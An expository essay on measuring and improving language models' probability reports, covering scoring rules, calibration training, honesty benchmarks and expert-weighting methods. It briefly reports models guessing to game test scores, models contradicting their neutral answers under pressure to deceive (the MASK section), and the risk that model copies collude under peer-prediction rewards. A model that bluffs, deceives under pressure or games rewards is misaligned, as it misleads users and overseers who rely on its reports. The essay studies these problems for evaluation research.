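Some scoring rules that look fair are not proper. Suppose an expert believes a claim with probability 0.7, and the analyst scores him by the distance between his report and the outcome instead of by its square. The expert's expected penalty would be 0.42 if he reported 0.7 but only 0.30 if he reported 1. Even a proper rule gives him little reason to be precise, since reporting 0.65 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.0025 to his expected Brier score.

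The derivation also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. If his client wants good news, an honest forecast may lose him the contract. In a contest that rewards only the winner, exaggerating is a gamble that can improve his chance of coming first. A flood forecaster who dreads missing a flood may say 10% when she believes 2%.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an expert who gains both from a good score and from the decision the report triggers. Suppose a regulator wants to approve a dam only if its engineer has a credence of at least 0.7 that it is safe, and the engineer values approval as much as a 0.04 improvement in Brier score. If the regulator approves any report of 0.7 or more, an engineer with a credence of 0.5 can get approval by exaggerating by 0.2, which worsens their expected Brier score by exactly $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Engineers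 with credences between 0.5 and 0.7 will therefore report 0.7. If the regulator sets the bar at 0.9 instead, only engineers with a credence of at least 0.7 will find it worthwhile to report 0.9. The regulator then makes the right decisions but doesn't get honest numbers, because everyone between 0.7 and 0.9 reports 0.9.

### Exams that reward guessing

Developers can train a language model with a scoring rule, which changes its weights. A user can instead describe the rule in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights and works only if the model already behaves as if the score mattered. Whether it does depends partly on how developers have scored it before.

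Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student who is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from leaving a blank. In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they prove that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. They also found that the vast majority of popular tests grade this way. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors. Developers use such scores to choose among models and training methods, so the scores can encourage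 guessing even if nobody trains a model on the tests.

AA-Omniscience, a factual test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. For the questions a model doesn't get right, the firm also reports how often the model answered wrongly instead of declining. In one of the firm's rankings, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort got 67% of the questions right and had a net score of 43, on a scale where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% wrong and declined about 9%, so it answered wrongly instead of declining on nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

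Such rates don't show which models are honest about what they know. A wrong answer may be a bluff or a sincere mistake, and a model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the same ranking, at 1%.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how each question will be scored. In one version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and declining scores a stated amount $t$. The model should then answer only if its credence in its answer is above $t$. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which declined more often as $t$ rose. But when $t$ was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question would have.

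Smaller models may respond to an explicit option to abstain but barely to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to a prompt with a threshold of 0.75 raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

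This can't be only because the models don't know their own chances of being right. Moon also told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it, and they scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Wording matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to decline multiple-choice questions when their confidence fell below a threshold. The instruction they used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which declined less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. They therefore generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. As Moon notes, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, a coherent test-taker has a credence of at least 25% in its best guess, so it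 should never decline at a 10% threshold.

Raising the penalty for errors should make a model decline to answer more often without changing how likely it thinks it is to be right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, but that they kept answering when that confidence implied they should decline.

Promising a reward for accuracy has shown no clear benefit. In the small pilot *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly, and some placed pretend bets on their predictions. The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that chance could explain. Studies of people can assume their subjects want more money, but *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that assuming any particular preferences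 for a model is hard to justify.

A safer approach is to ask the model for a probability without mentioning the stakes. The analyst, or a program, can then decide whether the probability is high enough to act on. Moon tried this by taking the probability each model gave that its answer was right and adjusting it using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat letting the models choose when to decline, but at 0.75 it did worse when the adjustment came from a different set of questions.

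### Training with the rule

During training, a model typically answers the same question several times and states its confidence each time. A program scores the attempts against the right answer and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. This works whether or not the model wants a high score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a model one point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states exactly $p$, the expected reward is

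$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

With the Brier score, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns a higher average reward for answers that are more likely to be right, so it gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that is easier to be sure about. The logarithmic score doesn't guarantee this. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, would earn an average of 0.25 with the Brier score but −0.19 with the logarithmic score. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0 with either score, so a model trained with the logarithmic score would learn to prefer the wrong answer.

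Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to the exam with a penalty for guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rule that gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Suppose a model states a confidence of $q$ and answers whenever $q$ is above $t$. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is $q - q^2/2$ if it is right and $-q^2/2$ if it is wrong. In both cases, this is exactly half the reward from their formula.

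Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, do use the logarithmic score, but they fix the answer first and train only the confidence, so the model can't benefit from a bad answer. The table shows the results of both methods, using the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

| Training and test | Error without the calibration reward | Error with it |
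|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, questions like those in training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, average of six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia like that in training | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, medical exam questions | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Both methods almost eliminated the error on familiar kinds of question without noticeably harming accuracy, but they helped less consistently on new kinds. Damani and colleagues also asked a model trained without the calibration reward to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. This reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The models in both studies had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

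Newer methods use the score in training in different ways. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the score to the probabilities a model assigns to each confidence figure it might write, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 7,000 questions about news events, once with each of five proper scoring rules. They tested the results on 965 further questions. All five rules improved the model's Brier score, which was 0.186 before training. Training with the Brier score lowered it to 0.165 and lowered the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. A rule that concentrates on whether forecasts fall on the right side of 50% lowered the Brier score only to 0.173 and the calibration error only to 0.095.

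### Calibrated, but reporting what?

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models' calibration, gives the usual justification for the Brier score: a model expects to do best by reporting its "true belief". This holds for the engineer, who has a credence and chooses a report with the score in mind. But in training, the outcomes determine the reward. In Damani and colleagues' proof, the best confidence to report is the actual chance that the answer is right, and the proof doesn't involve belief. A model that writes the right number therefore earns the same reward whatever process produced it.

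Suppose a model gets 95% of questions about capital cities right and 20% of questions about the birthdays of minor politicians. Training could teach it to write "95%" after the first kind and "20%" after the second. It would then be calibrated on these questions without having any credence about whether a particular politician was born on 4 March. Good calibration after training therefore doesn't show that the model has reported a credence it already had.

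Bani-Harouni and colleagues think that a model's internal state already contains information about whether its answer is true, but that the model uses it poorly until training teaches it to use it better. The improvement on medical questions supports this view, because memorizing success rates on trivia topics would not help with medicine. The lack of improvement on common-sense questions suggests that what the model learned was not fully general.

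The results with five scoring rules fit less well with the idea that training only gives a model a reason to report a credence it already has. For any given credence, the same report earns the best expected score under all five rules, so the trained models should have made much the same forecasts. Instead, their forecasts differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. This is only moderate evidence, because Turtel and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps and ran most of the rules only once.

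Training may also change the model's credence, whereas a bonus for the hydrologist is supposed to reveal hers without changing it. Only 27% of the events in Turtel and colleagues' training questions happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did. They may have learned that most events people ask about don't happen. That would make them better forecasters, but it would also make their forecasts poor evidence of what the original model believed.

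An engineer could fairly reply that the company can still treat the model like a rain gauge. Suppose temporary pumps cost $40,000 and a late opening without them would cost $100,000. The company should hire the pumps whenever the probability of a late opening without them is above 0.4. If the model's forecasts are calibrated and informative, this rule will keep costs down.

This is a good reply when the company has tested the model on similar questions. It is weaker for an unfamiliar kind of question, where the record may not apply and an average error of 0.21 could easily reverse the decision about the pumps. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model is hiding what it knows. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* distinguishes miscalibrated beliefs held in good faith from reports that misrepresent what governs a model's decisions, but a calibration score counts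 both as the same error.

### Questions nobody can mark

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to score answers against, and there may never be one for questions such as whether a policy was fair or how a river would have behaved without a dam. Economists have devised ways to reward honest answers to such questions by comparing people's answers with one another.

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposes a scoring method that gives respondents a reason to report what they believe. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of a panel call a policy fair, but the panel predicted 30% on average. Those who called it fair score $\ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29$, and those who called it unfair score $\ln(0.60/0.70) = -0.15$. Respondents also earn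 points for accurate predictions.

The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the policy fair will expect more people to call it fair than a critic will. She should therefore expect her view to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts, so she does best by reporting it. Prelec's proof assumes a large group of rational respondents who start from the same prior and expect one another to be honest.

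These conditions are hard to meet with instances of one model. The instances share weights, so one instance's answer contains little private information about the topic. If they accurately predict how often the model gives each answer, the actual and predicted shares will match, and every answer will earn $\ln 1 = 0$. Different models would disagree more, but an answer could also be surprisingly common because several models learned the same misconception.

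Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), pays a respondent according to how well her report predicts someone else's. Suppose each of two inspectors reports corrosion on 30% of dam gates, but when one has seen corrosion, the other reports it 60% of the time. The analyst then forecasts a 60% chance that the second inspector will report corrosion if the first does, and about a 17% chance if she doesn't. When the first inspector has seen corrosion, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 if she reports it and 0.42 if she doesn't.

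The inspectors could also predict each other perfectly by never reporting corrosion. People usually have to agree on such a scheme, but two instances of a model might adopt it without communicating because they have the same weights. Training with this reward could, for example, teach both to answer "yes" to every long question.

Training can also reward coherence, which requires the developer to know how the questions are logically related but not their outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the profit from the best Dutch book against the model as a training penalty. Andrews stresses that coherent beliefs can still be terrible, so this penalty can supplement other training signals but not replace them. It should apply only within a single role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether a model's probabilities ought to agree across roles.

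In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small models against a program that searched for profitable bets. Inconsistency between statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model's answers became uninformative, as they would be if it answered 50% to everything. Adding a reward for calibration prevented this collapse without reducing accuracy. However, a model with 7 billion parameters was both almost perfectly coherent and almost completely certain on most questions.

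Dragonevskiy also gives a reason why a model might have no single credence for such training to uncover. The training text might come from two equally prolific authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. If a question's style suggests with 70% probability that the first author is speaking, a perfect text predictor will affirm the claim with probability 0.7. If the style suggests the second author just as strongly, it will affirm the claim with probability 0.3. A bettor could exploit that gap with a Dutch book, making a sure profit of 40 cents on each $1 ticket. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts it perfectly. A penalty for disagreement between styles could lead the model to settle on one number, but that number might not have existed before the training.

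### Separating honesty from accuracy

A model can be honest and wrong, or say something true that it doesn't believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately by comparing two of the model's own answers. One comes from a situation that puts pressure on the model to deceive, and the other from neutral questioning. For example, a prompt might make the model a tobacco company's press officer and have a journalist ask whether smoking causes lung cancer. The researchers ask the neutral question more than once to check that the answer is stable, and they use the correct answer only to measure accuracy. For a claim that is true, the possible results are:

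| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Honest? | Accurate belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |

Ren and colleagues found that leading models under pressure often contradicted the answers they gave when asked neutrally, and that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models do this. The finding still shows why an accuracy score can't replace a measure of honesty.

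The method assumes that the neutral answer expresses what the model believes, so a model that had learned to give the same false answer in both settings would pass as honest. The method also assumes that the belief stays the same when the setting changes. If the pressured prompt contains something the model treats as evidence, the model's belief may have changed. If the model is predicting what a press officer would say, as Dragonevskiy's text predictor would, there may be no belief behind the two answers for the second to contradict.

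The problem is worse for credences than for yes-or-no answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to two questions about a blockade of Taiwan implied chances of 35% and 12%, though nobody had pressed it to deceive. If it had given 35% to a neutral questioner and 12% to one who wanted reassurance, the gap would have looked like a lie.

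## Can test questions show how far to trust a model's probabilities?

An analyst can also judge an expert by her record instead of her motives. Seed questions, which the analyst can score, provide a record within a single study. When 48 experts on food-borne illness advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

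Cooke's classical model turns such records into weights. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, allows the expert to be a person, a computer program or a combination of the two, so the same arithmetic could be applied to a language model.

### From ten answers to a weight

For each question, the expert states three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The hydrologist's values for the reservoir were 35%, 62% and 90% full. These divide the possible levels into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

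The calibration score measures how well her record fits those percentages. If $N$ is the number of seed questions, $p_k$ the probability she gave to range $k$, and $s_k$ the share of true answers that fell in it, the analyst computes

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}.$$

$T$ is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by bad luck. Analysts take it from a standard statistical distribution, chi-squared with three degrees of freedom. Suppose the hydrologist and an engineer each answer ten seed questions:

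| | Below the 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above the 95% value | $T$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Hydrologist | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Engineer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The hydrologist's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a higher score would require a fractional number of true answers to fall in a range. On six of the ten questions, the true answer fell outside the range that the engineer thought had a 90% chance of containing it.

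The information score rewards experts for giving narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretches it to include the true value if necessary, and adds 10% at each end. If range $k$ has probability $p_k$ and takes up a share $r_k$ of this span, the expert's score on the question is $\sum p_k \ln(p_k/r_k)$. The score is zero for someone who spreads her probability evenly over the span. If the span for the reservoir is 0 to 100, the hydrologist's values give shares of 0.35, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.10 and a score of 0.31. An engineer who answered 45, 60 and 75 would score 0.80. The score hardly depends on the true value, so anyone can raise it by naming three values close together.

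An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her average information score. If 0.31 and 0.80 are the averages over all ten questions, the products are 0.26 and 0.0014, and the hydrologist gets more than 99% of the weight. Cooke intended calibration to dominate. Information scores within a panel usually differ less than threefold, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by being precise.

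The analyst also sets a cut-off and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below it. With a cut-off, an expert gets the highest expected weight in the long run by stating what she believes. Analysts usually try every cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined panel the highest product on the seed questions. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their stated values instead can give a range that all of them consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert is 90% sure a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6.

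### Would a thousand questions be better than ten?

Ten seed questions are a compromise, since experts have limited time. Cooke says they reveal only large differences. Even if the hydrologist's ranges were so wide that all ten answers fell in the middle two intervals, five in each, she would still score 0.55.

A language model could answer a thousand seed questions in an afternoon, but a miscalibrated model's score falls as the test gets longer. Suppose a model's answers fall in the four ranges in the hydrologist's proportions of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Its calibration score would be 0.83 on ten questions, 0.03 on a hundred and practically zero on a thousand. The model is mildly overconfident at every length, with 20% of answers outside its 90% ranges, but a longer test gives stronger evidence of this. If a panel of models took such a long test, almost all the weight could go to one that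 was only slightly better calibrated than the rest. When two records differ in length, Cooke computes both scores as if each had the smaller number of questions, and an analyst could similarly treat a thousand answers as ten.

The score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that when questions share a cause, one surprise pushes many answers into the same range and makes a calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. This could happen with ten questions about ten regions in the same unusually dry year. In simulations, a test that should have failed 5% of calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the results for individual experts depended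 on how he modelled the connections between questions.

Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. Under Calleo's assumptions, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones. An analyst who takes a thousand questions from one health survey may therefore learn less about a model than from a thousand independent questions.

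### What the record shows about people

The best evidence for performance weighting comes from commissioned studies with real experts, most of it collected by Cooke and his collaborators. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when scored on the same questions used to set the weights, a test that favors them. For a fairer, out-of-sample test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, scored both methods on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better on average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, that many wins would have a probability of about 0.001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the count to 42 of 49 studies.

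"Better" here means a higher product of the calibration and information scores. In the 49 studies, the calibration score on unseen questions averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, so performance weighting scored better overall because it gave narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, its information score was typically about twice as high, roughly equivalent to halving the width of a 90% range. Someone planning a dam could reasonably still prefer equal weights, because they worry more about an outcome outside the range than about a vague forecast.

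Much of the dispute has been about how to run the test. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs out of sample and whether it gives experts a reason to be honest about each quantity. He left out one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others, and scored the panel on the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the seed questions of 13 studies in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

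Cooke also argued that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32 instead of 0.5. Leaving out a head gives heads the same low probability, so the panel underestimates the missing result every time. This is a good objection to Clemen's test, but it doesn't by itself show that performance weights are better. The later results are stronger evidence because they avoid most of the problem.

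Cooke replied that the incentive for honesty applies to an expert's long-run average, not to each answer, and that "rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality". An analyst choosing which experts to listen to mainly wants quality.

Performance weights can help only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel a thousand times, which produces imaginary experts who differ only by luck. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of most of the shuffled panels. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences among experts in about a fifth of panels. About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so a score as low as the engineer's is common.

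Even where the method works, the weights in a particular study can be unstable. A panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different subsets of 13 questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those had weights that ranged from zero to 100%.

### Weighting a panel of models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, applied the idea to language models. They had each model state a probability for every option in two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. In each subject, they used a fifth of the questions as seeds and the rest as the test.

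Their method, which they call Cooke weighting, scores each model in a subject by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Softmax, the formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, then turns these averages into weights, normally at a temperature of 1. Unlike Cooke's own method, this one doesn't multiply calibration by information, and it has no p-value or cut-off. Its weights are also much more even. Going by the models' average scores on MMLU-Pro, the best of seven would get only about three times the weight of the worst.

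Cooke has long opposed weighting experts by summing their scores on individual questions. He imagines two forecasters who each spread 1,000 forecasts evenly over ten levels from a 5% to a 95% chance of rain. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains whenever the forecast is above 50% and never otherwise. The second gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, but Cooke warns against basing decisions on her numbers. However, someone who knew her record could predict rain whenever her forecast was above 50% and no rain otherwise, and would never be wrong. Which forecaster is more valuable therefore depends on whether the analyst can correct the numbers.

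On a panel of three strong models, the choice of weights made little difference. Zheng and Zhang then added four weaker models and got these results on MMLU-Pro:

| Method | Correct answers | Brier score, summed over options | Wrong with over 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 88.0% | 0.231 | 3.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.2% | 0.259 | 5.0% |
| Equal averaging | 83.8% | 0.277 | 1.8% |
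| Weights from the share of seeds right in each subject | 85.3% | 0.264 | 1.8% |
| One log-score weight per model | 87.0% | 0.246 | 1.8% |
| Log-score weights in each subject | 87.8% | 0.231 | 1.8% |

The log-score weights clearly beat equal averaging, but the weighted panel of seven models was only about as accurate as the best model alone. An analyst could have just used the seed questions to pick that model. On the easier MMLU, the weighted panel got 94.3% right, slightly more than the best single model's 93.6%.

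The panel made fewer confident mistakes than Claude alone, but so did plain averaging. The panel's overall calibration error was higher, at 0.173 against Claude's 0.144. Averaging models that disagree lowers the confidence of the combined answer, so the panel, which was right 88% of the time, was probably underconfident. That suits a user who wants to avoid confident mistakes, but the panel's percentages still can't be taken literally.

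Giving each expert a separate weight for each subject helps most when models fail in particular subjects. Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy in economics was 67% with equal weights, 85% with one weight per expert and 89% with separate weights for each subject. This is the easiest possible case for this method, because the artificial experts failed in the same way on the seed questions and in the test.

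Subject weights also need more data. With five seed questions per subject, they gave 85.9% accuracy on the seven-model panel, slightly worse than the 86.5% from one weight per model. With fifty, they gave 87.4%, better than one weight per model.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Exam questions test probabilities spread over a few options, but most elicitations ask for quantities, and the ranges models give for quantities are far too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality, jobs and pay, and to give a 95% range for each. Depending on the model and its settings, the ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, compared with 40% for the engineer's 90% ranges.

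Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently help. Across the models that could reason, it widened the ranges relative to the estimates, but the ranges did not contain the truth significantly more often. GPT-5.2 did become more accurate, as its typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model looked better at low effort mainly because they answered fewer and easier questions at that setting. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

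The wording may explain part of the failure. One question asked for the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious and "a 95% confidence interval". A statistician could take this to mean the survey's sampling error. For a survey of 500 people in which 20% qualify, that is about 3.5 percentage points either way, however little the person answering knows about Germans. A model that interpreted the question this way would give a narrow range without being overconfident.

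That can't be the whole explanation, because models also give narrow ranges when no survey is involved. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on Fermi problems, which call for rough numerical estimates. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. They missed about one time in three, while a calibrated source would miss one time in a hundred.

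Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, avoided ranges altogether and had models state a full probability distribution for each of 178 statistics. To judge the results, they compared them with what someone could learn from a few randomly chosen records. This table shows how often the estimate of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the truth:

| Subject | Closer than an estimate from 5 records | Closer than an estimate from 30 records |
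|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | 37% | 9% |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 38% |

Overall, a model's distribution was about as useful as five real records. That helps when an analyst has no data, and combining the distribution with real records usually gave a better estimate than the records alone. Renda and colleagues also found only a weak link between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a narrow distribution was a poor sign that the model knew the subject. The models they tested are now old.

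### Stretching the ranges

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, the analyst can widen them. Hobor and colleagues did this with conformal prediction. The analyst asks the model a set of seed questions and divides each error by the width of the range the model gave. If the model estimates 40 with a range of 36 to 44 and the truth is 52, it is off by 12, which is 1.5 times the width. The analyst then finds a factor large enough to cover about 95% of these ratios and uses it to set the ranges for new questions.

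Suppose the factor is 1.8. On a new question, the model estimates that 25% of adults have some condition and gives a range of 20% to 30%, which is 10 points wide. The corrected range extends 1.8 × 10 = 18 points on each side of the 25% estimate, from 7% to 43%.

If the new question and the seed questions are like random draws from the same pool, the corrected ranges will contain the truth at least 95% of the time on average. This holds regardless of why the model's ranges were too narrow. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject. Epstein and colleagues reached 99% coverage on their puzzles with a similar method. Their score, which penalizes both wide ranges and misses, improved by 54%, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

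The guarantee needs more seed questions than people usually answer. With $n$ questions, the method orders the ratios from smallest to largest and uses the one at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. With 18 questions that position is 19, which doesn't exist, so the method needs at least 19 questions. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, but 15 is too few for a 95% guarantee. With 30 questions, the factor is the largest of the 30 ratios, so one unusual question can determine it.

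The corrected ranges can also be very wide. Factors were typically between 2 and 5, and the method adds the factor times the full width on each side, so the ranges became about 4 to 10 times as wide. If a health service will act only when more than 20% of adults have the condition, the model's own range of 20% to 30% seems to justify acting. The corrected range of 7% to 43% includes values well below 20%, so it may be better to collect some data first.

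The 95% guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. The method assumes that a narrow range means a small error, but Renda and colleagues report that this is barely true of the models they tested. The corrected ranges would therefore be too wide for some questions and too narrow for others.

Users of Cooke's model don't correct experts like this. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers take "calibration" to mean adjusting an instrument, and the method doesn't change the experts' numbers. Ten seed questions would also be too few to adjust those numbers reliably, and an expert might object to seeing her name beside a range she never gave. A language model can answer enough questions, and this objection doesn't arise. Correction is also more useful than weighting when every model on the panel is overconfident, since a cut-off of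 0.05 might exclude them all.

### When the record stops applying

Weighting and correction both assume that performance on seed questions carries over to the questions that matter. For human experts, this can fail even between nearby topics. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988) found that experts' results on general-knowledge questions did not predict their results on questions from their own field. A good seed question therefore comes from the same field as the questions that matter. For a study of steel production, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking what share of US pig iron is used in Indiana.

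A test question works on a steel expert because she probably hasn't memorised the answer, but a model may have read it in training. The model could then give a nearly correct median with a very narrow range, and its good record would not show how well it judges questions without a published answer. MMLU and its answers have been public for years, so good results on it may partly reflect memory.

A short test can miss this. If a model half remembers ten answers, five might fall just below its medians and five just above, with none in the outer ranges. Its calibration score would be 0.55 and its information score very high. On a hundred questions with the same pattern, the calibration score would drop to 0.0001, because about ten answers should have fallen in the outer ranges. Ranges that are much too wide would give the same counts, but the analyst can tell the two problems apart by the width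 of the ranges.

The safest seed questions are about things that haven't happened yet, but we have to wait for the answers. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends such questions for people too. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which compares models with panels of human experts, looks for expert studies published after the models' training ended, but finds few that are suitable. These studies also stop being safe once a newer model has trained on them, or if the model being tested can search the web.

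Renda and colleagues make new questions from public datasets. They filter a dataset by randomly chosen conditions and ask for an average, such as the mean weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The analyst can compute the answer, but probably nobody has published it. A model can still reach a good estimate by reasoning from related facts, which is closer to what the analyst needs it to do than recalling a published answer.

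Even with fresh questions, a model's accuracy in one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Hobor and colleagues found that the models came closer to the truth than always answering 50% would on 89% of the personality questions, but on only 61% of those from a US health survey. On the survey, the models' typical answer was 18% when the typical truth was 40%. A correction learned from the personality questions would not have fixed that gap.

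A developer can also replace a model without changing its name. The hydrologist will know much the same next month, but the new model may give quite different answers, so the old record no longer applies. Smaller changes can also invalidate a record. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, letting models search the web raised the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. A record therefore applies only to a particular version of a model with particular instructions, tools and reasoning effort, though repeating a seed test on a model is cheap.

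Models have one advantage over people here, because the analyst can ask each question in a new conversation, which prevents the model from learning from its earlier results. A person who learns that her first few ranges all missed may widen the next ones, and the analyst is then scoring someone who is changing during the test. Cooke wants experts who don't need to learn in this way.

### A corrected number is not a belief

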